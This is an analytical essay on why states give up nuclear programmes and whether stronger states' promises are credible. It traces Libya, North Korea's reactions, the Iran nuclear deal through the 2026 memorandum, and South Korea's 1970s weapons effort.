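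The better reply is that Libya would not have had a nuclear weapon by 2011 even without the deal. The state of its programme in 2003 is not enough to show this, since the war came more than seven years later. But American and British intelligence had already penetrated Khan's network, and in October 2003 they seized a cargo of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Libya was about to lose its supplier and had few people who could continue the work without him. Open defiance soon after the invasion of Iraq might also have brought an attack. Without the deal, Libya would most likely have been poorer and left with unfinished centrifuges, which would not have deterred anyone. Its chemical weapons did not prevent the intervention in 2011. About four tonnes of mustard agent were still awaiting destruction in 2013, some of it loaded in artillery shells, so Gaddafi had at least some in the country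 during the war.

On this view, Gaddafi gave up little real protection and gained several years of trade and recognition. Ploughshares Fund adds that the deal prevented a nuclear danger during Libya's civil war. That is a good reason for other countries to seek such deals, but not for a dictator to accept one.

### North Korean officials on Libya

On 22 March 2011, three days after the American strikes began, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression". He said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with talk of security and better relations and then "swallowed it up by force". An English text of his statement appears in Griswold (2011), *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, an article in a far-left American newspaper that sympathises with Pyongyang. Also on 22 March, Ruediger Frank, a Korea specialist at the University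 of Vienna, predicted in 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured a nuclear deal would now keep quiet.

North Korean state media returned to the theme after later nuclear tests. In 2013 the official news agency spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programmes halfway (Transcend Media Service, *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*). In January 2016 it named Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi as rulers who were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes (Inquirer, *N. Korea cites Kadhafi's 'destruction' in nuke test defense*).

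The argument nearly stopped a summit in 2018. In April, President Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said the administration was looking at "the Libya model" for North Korea, meaning the quick surrender of weapons before any reward. Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean deputy foreign minister, replied in a statement that BBC's *North Korea* printed in full. He rejected "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and accused Washington of trying to impose on his country "the destiny of Libya or Iraq".

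Vice President Mike Pence then warned on television that North Korea might end like Libya if its leader, Kim Jong Un, did not make a deal. Choe Son Hui, another senior diplomat, answered that her country had "paid a heavy price" to avoid following Libya, in a statement reproduced in the Korea Policy Institute's *North Korea Rejects the Libya Model; U.S Cancels the June 12 Summit* (2018). Trump called off the meeting within hours and revived it soon afterwards. As Davenport and Atlas point out, he seems to have thought "the Libya model" meant the war of 2011. Kim Kye-gwan replied to the cancellation by calling for a phased approach that would solve problems one at a time.

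These statements are propaganda as well as evidence, and they are not fully consistent. Both diplomats said in 2018 that it was absurd to compare a nuclear power with Libya, which in Choe's account had installed a few pieces of equipment and "fiddled around" with them. If his account is right, Libya never had a deterrent to give up. North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the 2011 war cannot explain why it built them. The war more plausibly strengthened the case for a policy North Korea had already adopted and made American security promises easier to dismiss.

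The policy has not softened. In September 2026 Choe, now foreign minister, said that North Korea was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever" (Hou, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*, 2026). Two months later Kim Jong Un called for building more, days after ignoring Trump's offer to meet (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons after ignoring Trump's*, 2026).

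### Why a powerful state is hard to believe

Strong states get what they demand by threats only about a third of the time, according to the summary of Pauly's book. This is surprising if success depends mainly on power. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a weaker state resists partly to protect its reputation, because giving in once may invite further demands. The stronger state could compensate by asking for less or adding a side payment. But its military strength makes it more likely to underestimate what its target has at stake, and so to offer too little.

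Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939, which Fearon had explained by the military value of the islands Stalin wanted. The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better information about Finland's fears would help with the problem Sechser describes but not the one Fearon describes, because Stalin could still use the islands once he had them.

Some details of the Libyan talks fit Sechser's theory. Gaddafi told Blair that he did not want to appear to have capitulated to Washington, and Libya declared in its announcement that it was acting "with its own free will". But the theory is about why a state accepts or refuses a demand. It does much less to explain why a bargain that both sides had accepted gave Libya no protection seven years later.

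Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro examine what makes the promise credible. A powerful state's threats are easier to believe because it is more likely to win a war, but its assurances are harder to believe because the same strength lets it come back with new demands. More power may therefore help or hurt, depending on which effect is larger. They argue that a strong state can offset the damage with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving states alone after they comply.

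They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to a group of islands administered by Japan. China promised peaceful relations but threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the area, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then answered as if they were advising the government.

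The table gives the average change in their answers after the researchers adjusted for party, education, age and other characteristics.

| Answer | Effect of Chinese military superiority | Effect of China having kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that China would leave American forces alone if the United States complied (five-point scale) | −0.213 | +0.351 |
| Belief that China would carry out its threat if the United States refused (five-point scale) | +0.451 | −0.068, not statistically significant |
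| Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.198 | −0.246 |

Greater power weakened China's assurances but strengthened its threats about twice as much, and respondents were more willing to give way to a stronger China. The experiment therefore doesn't show that power backfires overall. Cebul and colleagues suggest that it might backfire where a threat is already so credible that more strength adds little. Libya in 2003, with an American army in Iraq, was closer to that situation than the experiment was, since the typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to act on its threat. The effect on assurances was also small, with military superiority alone accounting for less than 1% of the variation in respondents' confidence in them.

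China's record had a larger effect. A history of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. This finding is the closest to the Libyan case because North Korea can judge the United States by its treatment of Libya, roughly as respondents could judge China by its treatment of Vietnam. It supports Frank's prediction about the direction of the effect but not its size, since the respondents were members of the American public giving advice about distant islands, while Kim Jong Un has to consider his own survival.

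The experiment measured whether people believe promises, so it can't show whether strong states keep them. In theory, a good reputation can make a government's promises more believable and also give it a reason to keep them, if it expects to need that reputation later. But this requires leaders to consider their reputation when they make decisions. Apart from the few junior staff who mentioned Iran, there is little sign that anyone in the White House did so in March 2011.

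### How Gaddafi came to accept the promise

Pauly argues that even a convincing threat fails unless its target believes that complying will spare it. His main evidence from Libya is that stronger threats kept failing. According to Gaddafi's foreign minister, Bush sent word through Algeria's president in 2001 that he would destroy Libya's weapons himself if Gaddafi did not get rid of them. Around that time, Libya bought its enrichment plant from Khan. During the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi told the minister "They will laugh at us," fearing that a confession would only give the Americans a case for attacking him too.

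Pauly argues that the United States and Britain gradually dealt with this fear. In 1998 they separated Libya's weapons from the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, in which Libyan agents destroyed an American airliner. Libya could now end UN sanctions by handing over two suspects for trial, while American sanctions depended on the weapons. In 2003 they kept the talks secret from people who might have wrecked them, including Bolton and the Israeli government. When they seized the centrifuge shipment that October, they told Gaddafi privately instead of announcing it. His son Saif later said that this discretion convinced his father they were not looking for an excuse to attack. In November they gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the official who ran it, which showed how much they already knew and so made it less dangerous for Libya to admit the rest.

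Pauly's strongest evidence comes from the last days of the talks. Libya had already shown inspectors the most secret parts of its programme when American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The capture made Gaddafi hesitate, although Vice President Dick Cheney liked to point out that Libya announced its decision five days later. Gaddafi went ahead only after Blair telephoned to assure him that the United States and Britain would respond well.

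The seizure of the ship is harder to interpret. The way it was handled reassured Gaddafi, but the seizure also showed him that his supply line was no longer safe, which made the programme less worth keeping. Either effect could have persuaded him, and the order of events does not show which one did. Accounts also differ on how much coercion took place. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) finds that the Bush administration made no explicit threats and set no deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the message sent through Algeria. Pauly relies heavily on what Libyans and Western officials said afterwards, because few American documents are publicly available and nobody knows what became of Libya's. He concedes that there is less direct evidence that Gaddafi noticed the efforts to keep hard-liners out.

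Even if Pauly is right about 2003, the assurances that persuaded Gaddafi were mostly evidence of what Bush and Blair intended. Both had left office by March 2011, and nothing they had done to show their sincerity bound their successors. Secrecy may have made this worse. The American negotiators worked without formal written orders, and their government never signed a security promise that later officials could have consulted. A signed promise might not have helped much, since Britain had signed one and still joined the bombing.

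## Iran, from the 2015 nuclear deal to 2026

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed because of it. Libya had given up its programme on mostly spoken promises, but the negotiators of the Iran agreement tried to address both sides' fears in writing, in a 159-page document. Nobody signed it, and the State Department told Congress that it was a set of political commitments, neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

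Iran has always maintained that its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

The parties had already tried a smaller exchange. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted or converted its existing stock, while the other governments released $4.2 billion of frozen Iranian money in instalments. If either side had stopped complying, the other would have lost only an instalment or a few months' work.

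### A year's warning

American negotiators estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to lengthen this breakout time to at least a year. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state runs, how good they are and how much partly enriched uranium it can feed into them, so the deal restricted all three.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Length of the limit |
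|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 of the oldest type, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% until the interim agreement | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | More than 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |

The 300-kilogram stockpile limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and at 3.67% enrichment only 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so to make one Iran would have had to start largely from natural uranium, with about a quarter of its former centrifuges.

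Iran stored the other 13,000 or so centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under IAEA monitoring. The deal didn't require it to destroy them. But Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, which closed the plutonium route for years. It could therefore reverse much, but not all, of what it had done.

Inspectors were to watch centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mills for 25. To cheat, Iran would have needed a secret supply of ore and centrifuges as well as a secret plant. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's parties could require it to let them in within 24 days of the inspectors' request.

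Critics objected to the expiry dates because a patient Iran could take the concessions, wait for the limits to lapse and then legally build an industrial-scale enrichment plant. President Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that after about thirteen years breakout times might have "shrunk almost down to zero". His administration replied that Iran's promise never to build a weapon had no expiry date, but the critics distrusted that promise without a long rebuild time to back it up.

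The order of the steps favoured the stronger states. Iran cut back its programme first, and the others lifted sanctions on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed the cuts. But Iran also regained access to frozen reserves abroad, one large benefit that nobody could easily take back. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of these reserves.

The rest of the sanctions relief depended on the United States continuing to hold back its sanctions. The president waived the relevant laws for a few months at a time, and the administration did not have to ask Congress to repeal them until 2023. Companies saw the risk that sanctions would return, and most large European banks stayed out of Iran even while the United States was keeping its promises. Iran's national airline ordered 180 aircraft from Airbus and Boeing and had received three, all from Airbus, when the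 sanctions returned.

### Two unequal remedies

If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions, so the deal included a "snapback" procedure that they could not veto. Any party that believed Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments could notify the Security Council, which then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring them back alone by vetoing that resolution. Including the earlier dispute-resolution stages, the process would take about 65 days.

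Iran's remedy was a statement in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran could also use the deal's dispute procedure to complain about the other parties, but the only penalty the Security Council could impose at the end was UN sanctions on Iran, so the procedure was useless against an American breach.

The two remedies were very unequal. The US president could reimpose American sanctions by order, without using snapback, and banks would comply within days. Iran needed months to rebuild a stockpile, and each step would bring it closer to provoking an attack and give the European parties grounds for snapback. If the United States broke the deal and Iran responded as the text envisaged, Iran could lose the UN's sanctions relief as well as America's, which is what happened, although it took seven years.

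Iran still had more protection than Libya. It kept functioning centrifuges, trained engineers and a domestic supply chain, so it could respond to a breach in ways that Gaddafi could not.

### The American withdrawal

In March 2015, before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He called the idea that Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy "a giant fiction", and his administration objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

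The IAEA's reports showed Iran within its main limits throughout. Iran slightly exceeded a cap on heavy water twice in 2016, then corrected the excess. The day after Trump's announcement, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, repeated that Iran was implementing its commitments. Iran's stockpile that month was about 124 kilograms of enriched uranium, under the limit of 203.

By November 2018 Washington had restored all the sanctions it had lifted, including those that threaten foreign companies with exclusion from the American market. The other six parties remained in the deal, but this then made little difference to Iran's economy. The French company Total left a major gas project in Iran. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to a few hundred thousand by late 2019. Britain, France and Germany founded a company, INSTEX, to handle trade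 with Iran outside the dollar system. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands for a new agreement, including an end to all enrichment and an Iranian withdrawal from Syria. A state that has made one concession often fears that more demands will follow, as they did for Iran.

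In the worked model, the stronger state stops making concessions once its rival is too far from a weapon to respond. Trump had campaigned against the deal and would probably have left it whatever the breakout time, so the model doesn't explain his motives. But the one-year breakout time did make leaving look low-risk, because Iran could not quickly produce a bomb in response. Iran did not even try to exceed the deal's limits for twelve months after the withdrawal.

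### Iran's measured breaches

President Hassan Rouhani's government spent that year waiting for Europe to make up the lost trade. On 8 May 2019 the government announced that it would start to exceed the limits. It set sixty-day deadlines and offered to return to compliance if the other parties restored the benefits.

Iran passed the stockpile limit on 1 July 2019 and the enrichment limit a week later, enriching uranium to only about 4.5%. In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and in January 2020 it declared that it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges. Inspectors stayed in the country throughout. Iran withdrew its concessions step by step, much as a staged exchange would grant them. Each step was small enough to make war an unattractive response, and each left Iran with something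 further to threaten.

Iran took larger steps after assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Its parliament responded with a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20% and curtail inspections unless sanctions ended. Rouhani opposed the law but had to carry it out, so American negotiators now faced a legislature that could constrain a president, as Iran's negotiators long had. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and restricted inspectors' access in February. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it started enriching to 60%.

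The table uses IAEA figures to show the growth, measured by the weight of the uranium alone. The last column divides the uranium-235 in the 60% material by the 25-kilogram benchmark. It does not account for losses in further enrichment or include the less enriched material.

| Date | Total enriched uranium | Enriched to 60% | Bombs' worth at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 124 kg | None | 0 |
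| November 2019 | 372 kg | None | 0 |
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | None | 0 |
| February 2022 | 3,197 kg | 33 kg | 0.8 |
| November 2024 | 6,604 kg | 182 kg | 4.4 |
| June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 441 kg | 10.6 |

Iran's restraint in the first two years won it some diplomatic support. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions through snapback, even though it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that the United States no longer had the right to do so, and the sanctions did not return. That October the UN arms embargo on Iran expired on schedule.

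Iran regained much less of the money through its breaches. In 2019 France proposed a $15 billion credit line in return for renewed compliance, but it needed American consent and was never extended. The United States lifted none of its main sanctions in response to the breaches. Iran's oil exports still recovered to well over a million barrels a day by 2023, mostly through discounted sales to China. President Joe Biden's administration enforced the sanctions less strictly, perhaps partly to avoid a nuclear crisis, but also to keep oil prices down. Whatever the reason, Washington could end this leniency at any time.

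Iran's retained option to expand its nuclear program therefore worked better for getting attention than for enforcing the bargain. The expansion also became harder to reverse, because Iran could ship out uranium and disconnect centrifuges but would still know how to build and run the better models.

### The guarantee that Biden could not give

Biden wanted to restore the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, but American officials said no president could give one.

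A treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which Biden had no prospect of getting, and it might not have helped much. George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Trump from one on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without asking the Senate. Congress could have written sanctions relief into law, but a later Congress could have repealed it. The risk that a successor will withdraw the concession means a disarming state needs a larger one, as the worked model showed. By 2021 Iran had good reason to put that risk far above 10%.

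The negotiators also looked for assurances that did not depend on promises. One idea was to keep Iran's advanced centrifuges in sealed storage inside the country instead of destroying them. Iran could then reinstall them quickly if the United States left the deal again, which would make leaving less attractive. But Iran could reinstall them just as quickly if it decided to cheat. Seals and cameras would give warning of this but would not delay it much. The 2015 deal already allowed this kind of storage for older centrifuges, but storing the newer models was a bigger risk for the United States because they enriched uranium several times faster.

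Another idea was to give foreign companies a grace period to finish their business if sanctions returned. That would have made short contracts safer, but it would have done little for a company considering an oilfield or a factory that takes ten years to pay for itself, the kind of investment Iran most needed.

The talks stalled in September 2022, partly over guarantees. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That autumn, Iran crushed mass protests and supplied Russia with drones for the war in Ukraine, which made a deal harder for Western governments to defend.

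Iran's fear of the next president proved justified when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and restored his "maximum pressure" policy in February. Iran may still have been wrong to hold out. A deal in 2022 would probably have brought it more than two years of freer oil sales and some of its frozen money. If its centrifuges had been stored nearby, a second American withdrawal would have left it richer and not much further from the bomb. The larger loss would have been the uranium enriched above 3.67%, which Iran would have had to give up and then produce again.

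### When more capability stops helping

By 2025 Iran had a much larger nuclear programme than the one it had traded away ten years earlier, but its bargaining position was worse. Volpe's argument that too much nuclear capability makes promises of restraint less believable may explain why. Volpe argues that a state has the most bargaining leverage around the point when it becomes able to make fissile material. Well beyond that point, its rival begins to think that the state wants the bomb regardless, or that no agreement could hold it back for long.

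Iran in 2013 fits this reasonably well. It had thousands of centrifuges but no uranium enriched above 20%, and it disposed of its 20% material under the interim agreement, which showed that it could stop. In 2025 it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level with no convincing civilian use, and several years' experience with advanced centrifuges. A promise to return to 3.67% was worth less to Washington because Iran could resume higher enrichment much faster. The Trump administration demanded an end to enrichment altogether.

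The comparison is inconclusive because other things had changed. Trump distrusted Iranian promises at any level of enrichment. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, and had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024, so an attack on Iran carried less risk. A larger nuclear programme gives a state leverage only if the programme survives long enough for the state to use it.

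### Attacks during negotiations

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and setting a sixty-day deadline. The two sides met in Oman on 12 April. Iran reportedly proposed an exchange in three stages. First, it would temporarily lower its enrichment to 3.67% in return for access to frozen money and permission to export oil. Then it would permanently end high-level enrichment and restore full inspections, while the United States lifted more sanctions and persuaded the Europeans not to use snapback. Finally, Congress would approve the agreement and Iran would send its highly enriched uranium abroad. Iran would therefore have kept that uranium until Congress had backed the president's promise.

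The negotiators held five rounds of talks. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants other than the new one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the new plant on the day Israel attacked and have never seen it.

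Under the 2015 timetable, the right to restore UN sanctions through snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, so Britain, France and Germany had to decide before then whether to use it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its uranium. Iran did not meet the conditions to their satisfaction, and on 28 August they triggered snapback by notifying the Security Council. Resolutions to prevent or delay the return of sanctions received only four votes in favour each, and UN sanctions came back on the night of 27 September.

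The clause worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it. Both have refused to recognise the result, however, which weakens sanctions that depend on all UN members to enforce them. The Europeans had also used up their only strong threat. They had opposed the American withdrawal, yet they imposed penalties on Iran for breaches it had begun in response. They argued that 60% enrichment and the loss of inspections had gone far beyond any proportionate response. This is hard to dispute, but the 2015 text had never set out what a proportionate response would be.

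American and Iranian officials resumed talks on 6 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Arab Center Washington DC's *Iran's Nuclear Leverage Survives the War* argues that Trump expected a quick victory and underestimated Iran's capacity to fight back. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad a few days later failed, and the United States began a naval blockade.

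### The Islamabad Memorandum

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that Pakistan had helped negotiate. The text in Reuters' *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (2026) has 14 points and opens with a promise by both countries "not to initiate any war or any military operation against each other". The two countries gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final deal. The table combines that text with the Iranian version, as summarised in China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

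| | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| From the signing | Starts to lift its blockade, ending it within 30 days; issues waivers for Iranian oil exports; adds no sanctions or forces | Gives commercial ships free passage through the strait for 60 days; maintains the "status quo" of its nuclear programme |
| As part of a final deal | Ends all sanctions on an agreed schedule; withdraws forces from near Iran; arranges with regional partners at least $300 billion for reconstruction | Dilutes its enriched uranium, at a minimum, under IAEA supervision; settles the question of enrichment |

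The United States also committed to making frozen Iranian funds available, through a procedure the two sides had yet to agree on. A binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal. Such a resolution had also endorsed the 2015 deal, but the United States withdrew from it anyway.

The first steps suited a staged exchange because each side could reverse its own within days. Washington could stop waiving sanctions, and Iran could close the strait again. In The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026), a senior American official described the arrangement as "a dial", with the United States providing more economic relief as Iran's behaviour improved. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the United States would at first waive sanctions but not end them. Iran had received that kind of relief from 2016 to 2018.

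The memorandum's nuclear terms were much vaguer than those of the 2015 deal. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that it has no provision for systematic inspections and that "status quo" is an odd phrase when nobody outside Iran knows what the programme now consists of (Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*). The phrase could mean a ban on all enrichment or only a promise not to expand. *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal*, published by JINSA, an American group that advocates close military ties with Israel, adds that Iran was not known to be enriching at any declared plant, but that inspectors could not confirm this.

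Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* calls the arrangement lopsided because Iran could dilute its uranium at home instead of exporting it. The objection has some force. Diluting 441 kilograms from 60% to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce almost nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than forty times what the 2015 deal let Iran keep. Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it again, so dilution would add to the rebuild time, but by less than shipping uranium to Russia did in 2015.

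The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes from almost twenty-five years of diplomacy with Iran that vague agreements fail and precise ones do better, even if their terms are generous. This is sound advice for Iran's side of the bargain, since precise limits let inspectors establish in 2018 that Iran was complying. But those limits did not stop the United States from leaving the deal, because Trump did not base his case for withdrawal on a breach of them.

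The memorandum lasted three weeks before the fighting resumed. Negotiators met in Switzerland on 21 and 28 June, but on 8 July Iran attacked commercial ships to assert its control of the strait. The text had granted free passage for only sixty days and left the strait's future administration to later talks, so Iran had a reason to establish its claim early. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, counted the renewed fighting among the main obstacles to a final deal. The sixty days ended on 17 August without a final deal.

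### What the bombing did to each promise

The attacks made Iran's known route to a bomb longer. They also made the threat of another attack believable, which in principle should reduce the concessions Iran can demand in exchange for restraint. But they made it harder to check whether Iran is keeping its promises and gave Iran less reason to believe American ones.

Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on material such as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and by November 2026 the agency had gone seventeen months without one. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran Watch estimates ten to fifteen, with the upper figure assuming less than 18 kilograms of uranium-235 in each bomb.

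The agency reported on 13 November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The agency may be worried that Iran is moving some of the uranium to the new plant. Before the attacks, the United States at least knew how much material Iran had and where it was.

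Iran says inspections cannot resume while Trump threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Liechtenstein reports that Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Both positions make some sense, since Iran is legally obliged to admit inspectors, but a government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide what it has left.

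The killing of Khamenei removed another restraint, though its strength is uncertain. His adviser Kamal Kharrazi had said that Iran was able to build nuclear weapons and that a religious ruling by Khamenei kept it from doing so, but that this could change if the country's existence were at stake, which is arguably now the case. Western governments never put much trust in the ruling.

The United States mainly lost the ability to assure a state that it would be safe if it negotiated or complied, because both campaigns began during talks. The bargaining case for force is that the threat of attack reduces the concession the weaker state would accept. In the worked model, with a rebuild time of one period, that concession is 0.46. If an attack would defeat half of all attempts to build, and a defeated attempt would leave the state with 0.2 per period for ever, the value of building falls from 4.6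 to 2.8 and the state would accept 0.28.

But suppose there is also a chance r, in every later period, that the stronger state attacks even though the weaker one is complying, with the same result. The lowest acceptable concession becomes

x ≥ 0.28 + 0.72r

A 10% risk raises it to 0.352. A 25% risk returns it to 0.46, so the stronger state gains nothing from the threat. Iran may well put the risk above 25%, since it was attacked twice in nine months during negotiations. On 4 November Trump told reporters that he would "do it again", because in the long term bombing was "the only answer".

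Neither government now seems in a hurry to make concessions for a deal. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need one, since "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait". He told Vice President JD Vance, who had just proposed direct talks in a letter to Tehran, to concentrate on domestic matters. A stronger state that believes its rival can no longer build nuclear weapons has no reason to offer concessions, as in the last row of the model's table. But unlike in the model, nobody has verified that Iran has lost this ability. The Arms Control Association thinks Trump is unlikely to escalate, because both Republicans and Democrats would probably object.

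Iran has also acquired leverage that does not depend on uranium. A Revolutionary Guards naval commander claimed in December that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). Closing the strait hurts other countries immediately, whereas enrichment only threatens to hurt them later, so Iran now has the quick remedy it lacked in 2018. But the closure also hurts Iran and has not ended the American blockade.

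Iran has not given up its older leverage either. Its security chief has repeated that enriched uranium will not leave the country under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In an interview published on 6 December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States. He said Washington would have to either meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence before technical talks could start, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He still regards the June memorandum as an available basis for negotiation.

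## South Korea and the continuing price of restraint

South Korea tried to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s, stopped under American pressure and has gone without them since. The United States has protected it throughout. No single document from the 1970s sets out this exchange of protection for restraint. The two countries had signed a defence treaty in 1953, and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, but officials linked the two commitments in private talks, mostly in 1975 and 1976.

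South Korea's main reward for restraint is American military protection, whereas Iran's was sanctions relief. The United States keeps troops in South Korea and promises to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons (the "nuclear umbrella").

### Park's weapons programme

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, doubted American protection well before he sought a bomb. North Korean commandos attacked his residence in January 1968, and he thought Washington reacted weakly to that and later incidents. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided, despite his objections, to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in South Korea. It promised about $1.5 billion in military aid over five years as compensation. The troops left in 1971, but Congress cut the aid requests. By the time James Schlesinger became defence secretary in 1973, the aid was about $230 million behind schedule,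 according to the OSD Historical Office's *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia*, part of the Pentagon's official history.

Park began considering a nuclear option in 1972 and authorised a warhead design effort in December 1974 as part of a secret programme, Project 890. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, describe the programme using a June 1978 CIA report. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on the warhead, and the missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976. The CIA thought the warhead group "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence".

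South Korea also needed plutonium. It arranged to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France and negotiated with Canada for a research reactor like the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

American officials disagreed about how close this brought South Korea to a weapon. In November 1974, an alert prepared for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned that South Korea could have one by 1980 if it violated safeguards. Two months later, the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975) judged that the country could not produce a device in less than ten years. According to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), an annotated collection of declassified documents, the State Department then told its embassy in Seoul that the study had found a weapon possible *within* ten years.

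### The fight over the French plant

In June 1975, weeks after South Vietnam fell, Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea was honouring the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States removed its nuclear umbrella, he added, "we would have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves".

The Ford administration decided to stop the French plant. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo by the White House aides Lodal and Elliott, describes a proposal for the embassy to ask Seoul not to proceed and to warn that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly a loan for Kori II, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. But the aides thought the State Department, in arguing for this approach, had avoided the underlying difficulty, which was South Korea's wish for long-term nuclear guarantees and "our inability to provide them".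 They wrote that South Korea's basic incentives to build nuclear weapons would remain even if the plant were cancelled.

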